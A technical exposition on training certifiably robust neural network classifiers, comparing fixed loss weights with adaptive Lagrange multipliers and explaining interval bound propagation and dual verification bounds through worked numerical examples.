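# Lagrangian and constrained optimisation for training certifiably robust neural networks

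## Robustness certificates and the constrained training problem

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input, known as adversarial perturbations, can change that prediction even when a person would barely notice them. A network is certifiably robust at a given input if there is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size alters its prediction. Training a network so that such proofs succeed usually lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Whoever trains it therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much robustness, and build that decision into the optimisation. One way is constrained optimisation, which sets the required robustness as a constraint and searches for the most accurate network that satisfies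 it. The Lagrangian is the standard way to turn such a constraint into a term of the training loss.

### Attacks and certificates

The perturbation radius ε is the largest input change, measured in a stated norm, against which the network must be stable. Work on certified training mostly uses the maximum norm, which lets every input coordinate change by up to ε at once. On an image, a radius of 8/255 lets every colour value shift by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the network's prediction on a given input. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves stable within the radius.

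The obvious way to test a network's robustness is to attack it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss (the training penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer) and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. The network's accuracy under this attack is its empirical robustness. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the loss has many local peaks and the search can stop at one that isn't the highest. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network and a handwritten eight. At a radius of 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to change the prediction, but exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same radius that the network classified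 as a two.

A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the network's prediction. For an input $x$ with correct class $y$, the margin over a wrong class $i$ is the difference between their scores, $z_i(x) = f_y(x) - f_i(x)$. The network is robust at $x$ if every margin stays positive throughout the radius. A complete verifier determines exactly whether this holds, typically by splitting the problem into cases, but the task is NP-complete and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verification can be slow even for small images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, allowed up to 1,000 seconds per input and spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks from a single training method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An incomplete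 verifier is faster because it only computes a guaranteed lower bound $\underline{z}_i$ on the minimum margin. If all these bounds are positive, the input is certified. If any is not, the result is inconclusive, since the network may be fragile or the bound may be loose.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, puts attacks and bounds into one chain of inequalities:

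$$\mathcal{L}(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y)\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x,y).$$

The left side is the loss at the point $x_{\text{adv}}$ that the attack found, the middle is the true worst-case loss, and the right side is the verified loss, computed by replacing the real margins in the loss function with the guaranteed margins $\underline{z}_i$. The right-hand inequality requires a loss that depends only on differences between scores and rises with the score of any wrong class. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, meets both conditions.

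*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial training as minimising the attack loss, a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training as minimising the verified loss, an upper bound. It notes that adversarial training produces complex networks that are hard to verify and remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. Gowal and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a perturbation radius of 0.1. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 0.59% of clean test images and 1.34% under PGD attack, but the verifier could not establish a useful bound on its error in the time allowed. A network they trained on guaranteed bounds had higher error rates, 1.06% and 2.11%, but its error under any perturbation within the radius was provably at most 2.23%.

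On harder images, certified training loses far more accuracy. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared the best certified training they could find with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Certified training had up to 25 percentage points more clean error and up to 15 points more error under attack. The exception was MNIST in the maximum norm, where certified training resisted attacks better. Methods have since improved. Kaulen and colleagues report a network with 79.87% clean and 64.54% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. At 8/255, however, they reach only about 35% certified accuracy, with clean accuracy between 51% and 55%. Even these figures overstate performance, because the researchers tuned settings on the test set, as is common in the field. Tuning on separate validation data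 gave worse results, and they conclude that the practice has substantially inflated the performance reported for IBP-based training, the family of methods they tested.

### Interval bound propagation on one input

The cheapest incomplete verifier, and the one behind most certified training, is interval bound propagation (IBP). It passes a lower and an upper limit through every layer of the network. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ and offset $c$, it is convenient to track the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each interval:

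$$\mu' = W\mu + c, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never decreases as its input rises, so it can act on the two limits separately. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

An example network has two inputs, two classes and the hidden units $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. The margin of the correct class is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.4$. The input is $x = (1, 0.5)$, and perturbations can be as large as ε = 0.2 in the maximum norm. Without any perturbation, $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 1.5$, so the margin is 0.6.

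Within the radius, $x_1$ ranges over [0.8, 1.2] and $x_2$ over [0.3, 0.7]. Both hidden units stay positive on these ranges, so the ReLUs change nothing, $x_2$ cancels, and the margin is $2x_1 - 1.4$. Its true minimum is 0.2, at $x_1 = 0.8$, which is positive, so the network is robust within this radius.

IBP cannot show that the margin is positive. Each hidden unit's interval has half-width 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the intervals are [0.1, 0.9] for $h_1$ and [1.1, 1.9] for $h_2$, and the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 + 1.1 − 1.4 = −0.2. No input attains this bound, because $h_1$ reaches 0.1 only when $x_2 = 0.7$, while $h_2$ reaches 1.1 only when $x_2 = 0.3$. IBP combines the two minima because it bounds each unit separately and ignores their shared input.

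With two classes, cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, and the three margins translate as follows:

| | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| True worst case within the radius | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| IBP bound (verified loss) | −0.2 | 0.80 |

An attack that reached $x_1 = 0.8$ would find the true worst-case value of 0.60, but a weaker attack that stopped at $x_1 = 0.9$ would find only 0.51 and make the network look safer than it is.

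The gap between 0.60 and 0.80 comes from this particular set of weights. Near $x$, a network with a single hidden unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and margin $2h - 1.4$ computes the same function, and IBP gives its exact minimum, 0.2. Minimising the verified loss can therefore enlarge the true margins and also move the weights towards a form in which the bound is tight. Gowal and colleagues observed this tightening. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP alone bounded the error of their IBP-trained network at 8.21%, against 8.05% from a solver that needs far more computation. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 the gap was wider, 55.88% against 49.98%. Keeping the bound tight also restricts what the network can compute, which is plausibly part of why clean accuracy falls.

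### The constrained problem and its mirror image

Suppose a designer needs a certain level of robustness and wants the best clean performance compatible with it. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x,y)\big]\le b.$$

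The number $b$ is the constraint level, the largest average verified loss the designer will accept. A network is feasible if it satisfies the constraint. In the mirror image, the requirement falls on clean performance and robustness becomes the thing to improve:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le \rho.$$

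The choice between the two depends on which requirement is non-negotiable. A limit $b$ is appropriate when a regulator demands a certain level of robustness, and a limit $\rho$ when a company cannot ship a classifier less accurate than its current one. Varying either limit over its range traces the same trade-off curve, which gives the best value of one loss attainable at each value of the other.

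Both forms appear in the literature on constrained learning, but with training based on attacks, which does not produce certificates. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) minimises clean loss subject to a limit on the average loss over adversarially perturbed inputs. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) minimises worst-case loss subject to a limit on clean loss, and estimates the worst case by searching for perturbations.

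Replacing the attack loss with the verified loss barely changes the algebra, but it changes what satisfying the constraint means. Attack-based constraints tend to err by accepting fragile networks. In the worked example, if the weak attack's figure of 0.51 were used, the network would pass a limit of 0.55 on the attack loss, although its true worst-case loss is 0.60. Verified constraints tend to err by rejecting sound networks. The same network would fail a limit of 0.70 on the verified loss, although its true worst-case loss is well within that limit.

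### What the constraint level guarantees

A loss of 0.3 means little to someone who wants to know how many inputs are safe, but a short calculation connects the two. In terms of the guaranteed margins, the verified cross-entropy is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i\ne y} e^{-\underline{z}_i}\Big).$$

If an input has no certificate from these bounds, at least one $\underline{z}_i$ is zero or negative. Its term in the sum is then at least 1, and the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Misclassified inputs fall under the same rule, since their margin is already zero or negative before any perturbation. No input has a negative loss, so the average verified loss is at least $\ln 2$ times the uncertified share. Turned round,

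$$\text{uncertified share}\;\le\;\frac{b}{\ln 2}.$$

Guaranteeing 60% certified accuracy this way means keeping the uncertified share to at most 0.4, which requires $b = 0.4 \times 0.693 \approx 0.277$. If $b$ is 0.693 or more, there is no guarantee of any certified accuracy.

The bound is conservative, often very conservative. With 1,000 inputs, $b = 0.277$ allows a total loss of 277. Four hundred inputs with a loss of $\ln 2$ each would reach that total, but so would forty inputs with a loss of 6.9 each, which could leave 96% of the inputs certified. With more than two classes, a certified input can also have a high loss. If all nine margins in a ten-class problem are barely positive, the certificate holds and the loss is close to $\ln 10$, about 2.3. A complete verifier may also certify inputs on which IBP fails. Networks that do not meet the bound $b = 0.277$ may therefore still reach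 60% certified accuracy, and a designer who requires the guarantee gives up some clean performance.

The same inequality helps check whether a loss limit is realistic. A network with certified accuracy $A$ has an average verified loss of at least $(1-A)\ln 2$ on the same data. Kaulen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.35% for an IBP-trained network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Its loss must therefore be at least 0.448, well above a limit of 0.277. It is an open question whether any network of that kind can meet this limit.

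The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the average. Training uses a finite sample, but the designer cares about unseen inputs. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) counts learning as successful only if, with high probability and given enough samples, the network comes close to the best attainable objective and exceeds each limit on the full distribution by no more than a small tolerance. For a weighted sum of losses, ordinary learning theory can show that the total carries over to new data, but this does not guarantee that the robustness term does.

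An average constraint does not control which inputs go uncertified, and they may all belong to one class. A stricter alternative is to require $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x_n,y_n)\le b$ for every training example $n$. If $b$ is below $\ln 2$, meeting these constraints certifies the entire training set. Chamon and Ribeiro's general formulation allows both kinds of constraint. The per-example kind needs a separate multiplier for each example and leaves no room for exceptions, so one mislabelled image could make the whole problem infeasible. Even the best networks on CIFAR-10 leave a third or more of test inputs uncertified, so the average form is the more realistic starting point for image classifiers.

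### Three ways to impose robustness

The simplest approach is a fixed weight. The trainer adds the two losses and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] + w\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}],$$

with $w$ chosen before training or changed on a preset schedule. Gowal and colleagues train this way; by the end of their schedule the clean and verified losses count equally, so $w = 1$. No constraint level appears anywhere in this expression. A larger $w$ will generally bring a lower verified loss, but how low becomes clear only after training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties, illustrate the cost with a problem unrelated to robustness. Searching for the weight that would make half of a network's parameters zero took seven full training runs.

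An adaptive multiplier keeps the level in view. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}]-b\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and the aim is to minimise over the weights $\theta$ the largest value that any multiplier $\lambda$ can produce. If a network violates the constraint, the bracket is positive and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the total as large as one likes, so the minimisation rules that network out. If the network satisfies the constraint, the bracket is zero or negative, the largest total comes at $\lambda = 0$, and only the clean loss remains. The min-max problem is therefore the constrained problem in another form. In practice the training procedure raises $\lambda$ while the verified loss exceeds $b$ and lowers it while there is room to spare.

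Direct enforcement restricts the weights themselves instead of adding a loss term. Chamon and colleagues explain why this suits some requirements better than others. A limit on the size of the weights is a simple geometric condition, so after each training step one can project the weights back to the nearest point that satisfies it. A limit on the average loss over unknown data gives no such simple condition and cannot be evaluated exactly. Direct enforcement therefore needs a condition on the weights that implies robustness, such as a cap on how fast the output can change with the input. In the worked example, each hidden unit changes by at most 2 per unit of input change in the maximum norm. The margin adds two such units, so it changes by at most 4. This allows a drop of 0.8 at radius 0.2, and the bound is again −0.2. If the weights had kept the rate below 3 while preserving the clean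 margin of 0.6, the bound would have certified robustness at this radius.

Many people call any loss with a weighted penalty a "Lagrangian", even when the penalty weight is fixed. With $\lambda$ fixed at $w$, the Lagrangian differs from the weighted sum only by the constant $-\lambda b$, which does not affect the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Ramirez and colleagues therefore treat fixed penalties as the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero. But fixing $\lambda$ also removes the level $b$ from training, so nothing pushes the verified loss towards it. Strictly, a Lagrangian method adjusts $\lambda$ to solve the constrained problem. A hand-picked penalty weight solves that problem only if it happens to match the right multiplier, and for non-convex models such as neural networks there may be no such weight.

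## Multipliers inside the certificate

Lagrange multipliers also appear inside the calculation of the verified loss. The network's weights stay fixed during this calculation, and the multipliers help bound how far the margin can fall when the input moves within the perturbation radius. Some papers write λ for these inner multipliers and others write it for the weight on robustness, so the two are easy to confuse. All the results below concern certified robustness, but none of these works uses an outer multiplier that adapts to hold the verified loss at a stated level.

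### Any multipliers give a valid bound

An adversary looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss. For a single wrong class, that means minimising the margin. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, write this search as an optimisation problem whose constraints are the network's own layer equations. Let $a_k$ be the inputs to the ReLUs in layer $k$ and $h_k$ their outputs, with $h_0$ the perturbed input and $K$ hidden layers. Apart from a change of sign, their problem is

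$$p^\star=\min_{h,a}\; v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(a_K)+d\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_k=W_kh_{k-1}+c_k,\quad h_k=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_k),\quad \|h_0-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $v$ and $d$ turn the last hidden layer into the margin. Solving this exactly is as hard as complete verification. The relaxed problem allows neighbouring layers to disagree and charges for the disagreement at rates $\nu$ and $\eta$, the dual variables:

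$$D(\nu,\eta)=\min_{h,a}\Big[v^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(a_K)+d+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nu_k^\top(W_kh_{k-1}+c_k-a_k)+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\eta_k^\top(\mathrm{ReLU}(a_k)-h_k)\Big].$$

The input still has to stay within the radius, and every hidden value within limits that a cheap method such as IBP supplies.

Now take the worst perturbation and the hidden values it really produces. They satisfy every layer equation, so all the added terms are zero and the bracket equals $p^\star$. This point is one of the candidates in the relaxed minimisation, and a minimum cannot exceed the value at any candidate. Therefore

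$$D(\nu,\eta)\le p^\star\qquad\text{for every }\nu\text{ and }\eta.$$

This is weak duality. The argument doesn't depend on how the multipliers were chosen, so a positive $D$ proves robustness against that wrong class even if the multipliers were guessed. The only restriction is that a multiplier on an inequality must not be negative, while a multiplier on an equation can be any real number.

The relaxed problem also takes little compute to solve. Once the layers no longer have to agree, the objective splits into separate terms for each hidden value, and minimising over each value is a one-dimensional problem with a simple solution. $D$ is concave in the multipliers, so gradient steps can move them towards the tightest bound, and the user can stop at any step and still have a valid bound.

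The two-unit network from the previous section shows the effect. Its margin is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2)-1.4$, with $a_1=x_1-x_2$ and $a_2=x_1+x_2$. At radius 0.2, their IBP ranges are [0.1, 0.9] and [1.1, 1.9], where the ReLUs change nothing. With the same multiplier $\nu$ on both equations, the bracket simplifies to

$$(1-\nu)(a_1+a_2)+2\nu x_1-1.4,$$

and minimising over the three ranges gives:

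| ν | Lower bound on the margin | Verified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.91 |

With $\nu=0$, disagreement is not penalised, and the result is the IBP bound. At $\nu=1$, the hidden values cancel, $x_2$ cancels as it does in the real network, and the bound equals the true minimum. Raising the multipliers further makes the bound worse than IBP's, but still correct.

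Even the best multipliers can give a loose bound. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the best value of $D$ equals the optimum of a known linear program. That program replaces each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be positive or negative, with the triangle between its graph and the straight line joining the graph's endpoints. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ is never negative, yet for $x$ between −1 and 1 the linear program gives a lower bound of only −0.25. A certificate can therefore be loose because the multipliers are poor or because the relaxation is loose.

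### Certificate variables trained with the network

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, were among the first to train a network and its certificate together. Their method covers networks with one hidden layer. It bounds how fast the difference between two class scores can change anywhere within the radius, by letting each hidden unit's slope take any value from 0 to 1 whatever the input. This leaves a non-convex quadratic problem, which they relax to a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. For classes $i$ and $j$ the program is

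$$R_{ij}(\theta)=\max_{P\succeq 0,\;\mathrm{diag}(P)\le 1}\langle M_{ij}(\theta),P\rangle,$$

where the matrix $M_{ij}$ depends only on the weights. No perturbation within the radius can shift the score difference by more than $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}R_{ij}$ in favour of class $i$.

Adding $R_{ij}$ directly to the training loss would mean solving an SDP at every step, because the weights have to make small a quantity that is itself a maximum. Duality turns that maximum into a minimum over new variables $q_{ij}$, and the training procedure can then minimise over everything at once:

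$$\min_{\theta,q}\;\sum_n\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)+\sum_{i\ne j}w_{ij}\Big[N\,\mathrm{eig}^+\big(M_{ij}(\theta)-\mathrm{diag}(q_{ij})\big)+\mathbf{1}^\top\max(q_{ij},0)\Big].$$

Here $N$ is the size of the matrix and $\mathrm{eig}^+$ is its largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative.

The weights $w_{ij}$ and the variables $q_{ij}$ have different roles. Raghunathan and colleagues write λ for the $w_{ij}$, but these are fixed weights. They chose a common value of 0.05 by hand tuning. In a second version, they rescaled the weights every 20 epochs (passes through the training data), giving more weight to class pairs that more often determined the worst-case bound. This improved both the certificate and the error under attack, but the rescaling did not respond to a required level of robustness.

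Gradient descent optimises the $q_{ij}$ along with the network's weights. Any values of $q_{ij}$ give a valid certificate, so the regularisation term gives a guarantee at every training step. For the finished network, the guarantee was almost as good as that from solving the SDPs in full, which took roughly ten minutes for each pair of classes.

The network had 4.2% clean error on MNIST, and a proof showed that no attack within radius 0.1 could raise its error above 35%. PGD raised the error to about 15%. The guarantee is now mainly of historical interest because Gowal and colleagues proved a limit of 2.23% at the same radius later that year, for different networks trained with IBP.

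### Wong and Kolter's fixed dual solution

A parallel method needs no inner optimisation. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start from the triangle relaxation and show that the dual of its linear program has almost the same form as backpropagation. The one difference is a free variable between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU. If the ReLU's input ranges from $l$ to $u$, they set this variable to $u/(u-l)$, the slope of the triangle's upper side, rather than searching for its best value. Weak duality guarantees that the result is a valid bound, and one modified backward pass computes it once the ranges are known. Because the calculation is differentiable, they can train the network on the resulting verified loss.

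The method extends to deeper networks and convolutional layers. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Wong and Kolter reached 1.80% clean error, 4.11% error under a PGD attack, and a proven upper bound of 5.82% on the error under any attack within that radius. Training took about five hours on one GPU and needed a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. A normally trained network had 1.07% clean error, but its error rose to 81.68% under PGD, and the proven upper bound was 100%.

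For a direct comparison, Raghunathan and colleagues obtained a network from Wong and Kolter with the same small architecture as their own, and applied both certificates to both networks:

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | SDP bound on error | Linear-programming bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The 99% figure is for a network that the other certificate proves robust on at least 65% of inputs. Each bound was informative only for the network trained to make it small, so poor certified accuracy may reflect a mismatch between the network and the verifier rather than a lack of robustness.

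### What later verifiers improved

Much of the later work searches for better multipliers for a trained network. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) makes two copies of each ReLU input, one in the layer that produces it and one in the layer that uses it, and applies multipliers to the difference between the copies. This keeps each ReLU's input and output tied together, so the method relaxes fewer constraints than the formulation of Dvijotham and colleagues. With the same multipliers, the new bound is at least as tight, although the two bounds are equal when both are fully optimised. Wong and Kolter's bound corresponds to one particular choice of multipliers.

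The gain is therefore in speed, which matters when a complete verifier computes thousands of bounds. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, Bunel and colleagues cut the average verification time from 509 to 385 seconds and the share of cases that hit the one-hour limit from 9.6% to 6.8%. A version that used a commercial solver averaged about 3,000 seconds and timed out on 54% of cases.

Complete verifiers close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. In the example with the bound of −0.25, splitting at $x=0.5$ makes the second ReLU zero on one side and linear on the other, and the bound rises to the true minimum of 0. Each split adds an inequality to the problem. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attaches a non-negative multiplier β to each of these inequalities. It then uses a few gradient steps to improve both the multipliers and the slopes that Wong and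 Kolter had left fixed. The paper reports verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than splitting methods based on linear-programming solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, a verifier built around this technique, in first place among thirteen tools.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, improved the relaxation itself. They described each ReLU by linear and quadratic constraints, attached multipliers to these constraints, and tightened the bound by taking gradient steps on the multipliers. For one adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.1, linear programming verified 0.4% of the test inputs, and their method verified 87.8%. The method took up to three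 hours per image for convolutional networks, far too long to repeat at each training step, and its bounds became looser as the networks grew.

### Inner and outer multipliers compared

| | Inner multipliers (ν, β, $q$) | Outer multiplier (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for | Violations of constraints that describe one fixed network | Average verified loss above the level $b$ |
| Movement during training | Towards a lower verified loss, like the weights | Up while the verified loss exceeds $b$, down while it is below |
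| Result of a poor value | A looser bound, still valid | A different network, which may miss $b$ or give up clean accuracy needlessly |

Weak duality is enough for the inner problem because a proof of robustness needs only a lower bound on the margin. The training problem, however, has to produce a network. Weak duality gives a lower bound on the best clean loss, but it doesn't supply weights that attain that bound, and there may be a duality gap between the bound and the best loss.

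The inner multipliers still affect the outer problem, because they determine the verified loss that the constraint limits. Suppose the data consist only of the input from the worked example, which failed the limit of 0.70 under IBP. With $\nu=0$ the constraint appears violated by 0.10, so an adaptive λ rises. With $\nu=1$ the verified loss is 0.10 below the limit, so λ falls. The network, input and limit are the same in both cases, but the loose bound at $\nu=0$ pushes training towards more robustness than the requirement calls for.

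In general, if one bound gives a verified loss at least as high as another's for every network, then every network that satisfies the constraint under the looser bound also satisfies it under the tighter one:

$$\{\theta:\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{loose}}]\le b\}\;\subseteq\;\{\theta:\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{tight}}]\le b\}.$$

The looser bound leaves fewer networks to choose from, so the best clean loss among them is the same or worse, and there may be no feasible network. The effect can be large. Linear programming leaves 99.6% of inputs uncertified for the MNIST network that Dathathri and colleagues verified, so by the $\ln 2$ rule from the previous section its average verified loss is at least 0.69, and any lower limit would exclude it. Under the tighter certificate, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.085.

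The tightest bound is not necessarily the best one to train on. Bunel and colleagues left IBP out of their main comparison because it was significantly looser than Wong and Kolter's bound on the networks they tested. Yet Gowal and colleagues reached a lower guaranteed error on MNIST by training with IBP than Wong and Kolter did. The architectures differed, so this is not a controlled test, but it is consistent with Gowal and colleagues' observation that the IBP bound tightens during training. The inclusion above also compares only the best networks that satisfy each constraint, which gradient descent may not find. Bunel and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds could help training avoid excessive regularisation, but they did not train any networks on their own bounds.

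A designer can also train a network with a bound that is fast to compute, then certify it with a tighter, slower one. Better inner multipliers may then let the designer prove more inputs robust, but they cannot restore the clean accuracy the network lost by training to satisfy the looser bound.

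## Fixed weights in certified training

Certified training must balance the verified loss against performance on ordinary inputs. The leading methods do this with fixed weights, and none of them holds the verified loss at a stated level. The results below concern certified robustness unless otherwise noted.

### The IBP loss and its final weight

IBP training mixes the clean and verified losses in proportions set by κ, a number between 0 and 1:

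$$\kappa\,\mathcal{L}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

Gowal and colleagues started at κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and slowly lowered it to 1/2. They found that lowering κ gradually gave networks higher clean accuracy, and that a final value of 1/2 worked well on all four image datasets they used.

Kaulen and colleagues say that Gowal and colleagues lowered κ to 0, which removes the clean loss from the objective. The original paper contradicts this, but the description does fit what many later researchers did. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, call κ = 0 a common setup in earlier work. Even at κ = 0, training puts some pressure on clean errors, because the clean loss is never higher than the verified loss.

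A programming problem also hindered the use of intermediate weights. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that retrains certified training methods under common conditions, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) traced the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its average and spread over a batch of inputs. Some implementations used different batch statistics for the clean and robust losses within a training step, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks and could not be combined properly. Mao and colleagues fixed this by using the same statistics for both.

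### Converting weights to multipliers

Dividing a loss by a positive constant doesn't change which network minimises it. Dividing the IBP loss by κ gives the clean loss a weight of 1 and leaves the verified loss with the multiplier

$$\lambda=\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}.$$

At κ = 0.5, λ is 1, so a fall of 0.1 in the verified loss offsets a rise of up to 0.1 in the clean loss. At κ = 0.1, λ is 9, and the same fall offsets a rise of up to 0.9. At κ = 0, the training loss no longer includes the clean loss, so no finite λ corresponds to this weight. If the training loss contains other penalties, such as one on the size of the network's weights, the conversion must divide those by κ too.

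Under this conversion, lowering κ at a constant rate raises λ unevenly. As κ falls from 1 to 1/2, λ rises from 0 to 1 but is only 1/3 at the halfway point. If κ continued towards 0, λ would reach 9 at κ = 0.1 and 99 at κ = 0.01.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

More recent methods replace the clean loss with an attack loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two estimates of the worst case:

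$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

An α of 0.01 therefore gives a λ of about 0.0101.

SABR controls the balance between the attack loss and the verified loss through the size of a box, rather than by weighting the two losses. It runs a PGD attack to find a damaging input within the perturbation radius ε. It places a box of half-width τε around that input, shifted if necessary to stay within the radius, and passes only this box through the network with IBP. At τ = 1, the box fills the whole region and the result is the ordinary verified loss. As τ shrinks to 0, the result approaches the attack loss.

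The two-unit network from the earlier sections illustrates both methods. At radius 0.2, its true worst-case loss is 0.60 and its IBP loss is 0.80. Suppose the attack finds the true worst case, at $x_1=0.8$. With τ = 0.5, the SABR box has half-width 0.1 and covers $x_1$ from 0.8 to 1.0. On this box, IBP gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin, so the loss is 0.69.

| α or τ | MTL-IBP loss | SABR loss |
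|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The columns are nearly equal because this small network is linear throughout the region. In a deep network, IBP's error compounds with each layer, so the two losses can differ much more. De Palma calls losses of this kind expressive, meaning one parameter moves them continuously from the attack loss up to the verified loss. CC-IBP, a third loss in this family, averages the margins instead of the losses.

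Unless α = 1 or τ = 1, a low value of these losses guarantees little about certified accuracy. If the average MTL-IBP loss is $m$, the average verified loss is at most $m/\alpha$, because the attack loss is never negative. By the $\ln 2$ rule from the first section, the uncertified share is then at most $m/(\alpha\ln 2)$. With α = 0.01, guaranteeing 60% certified accuracy from this bound would require $m\le 0.0028$, one hundredth of the limit on the verified loss itself. The SABR loss gives no guarantee for perturbations outside its small box. Training with these methods therefore has to be followed by a complete verifier to establish the certified accuracy.

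### Why equal multipliers are not comparable

A multiplier of λ = 0.0101 corresponds to κ = 0.99 in the IBP loss and to α = 0.01 in MTL-IBP, but the two settings produce very different training because λ weights the verified loss relative to the clean loss in the former and to the attack loss in the latter. With κ = 0.99, the training loss is almost entirely clean, which does little to make the network robust. The MTL-IBP loss at α = 0.01 is almost entirely an attack loss, so the network becomes empirically robust even without the verified term.

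The verified loss itself also varies between methods. In the two-unit network, IBP gives a verified loss of 0.60 at radius 0.1 and 0.80 at radius 0.2, although the weights are the same. A tighter certificate lowers the figure as well. CROWN-IBP, for example, uses IBP for the hidden layers and a tighter linear relaxation for the final output. Its users often start training with the tighter bounds and move towards plain IBP:

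$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}=\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}+(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}},$$

with β falling on a preset schedule. (This β is unrelated to the multipliers in Beta-CROWN.) Even if κ stays constant, λ then applies to a different quantity at the end of training than at the start. SABR's τ has no equivalent λ, because it changes the loss function instead of weighting one loss against another.

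### Raising the radius during training

The perturbation radius ε has its own schedule. At ε = 0, the IBP bounds equal the network's ordinary outputs, so the verified loss equals the clean loss and κ has no effect. As ε rises, the two losses differ and κ begins to have an effect. In the two-unit network, the clean loss stays at 0.44 while the verified loss rises from 0.44 at ε = 0 to 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.80 at ε = 0.2.

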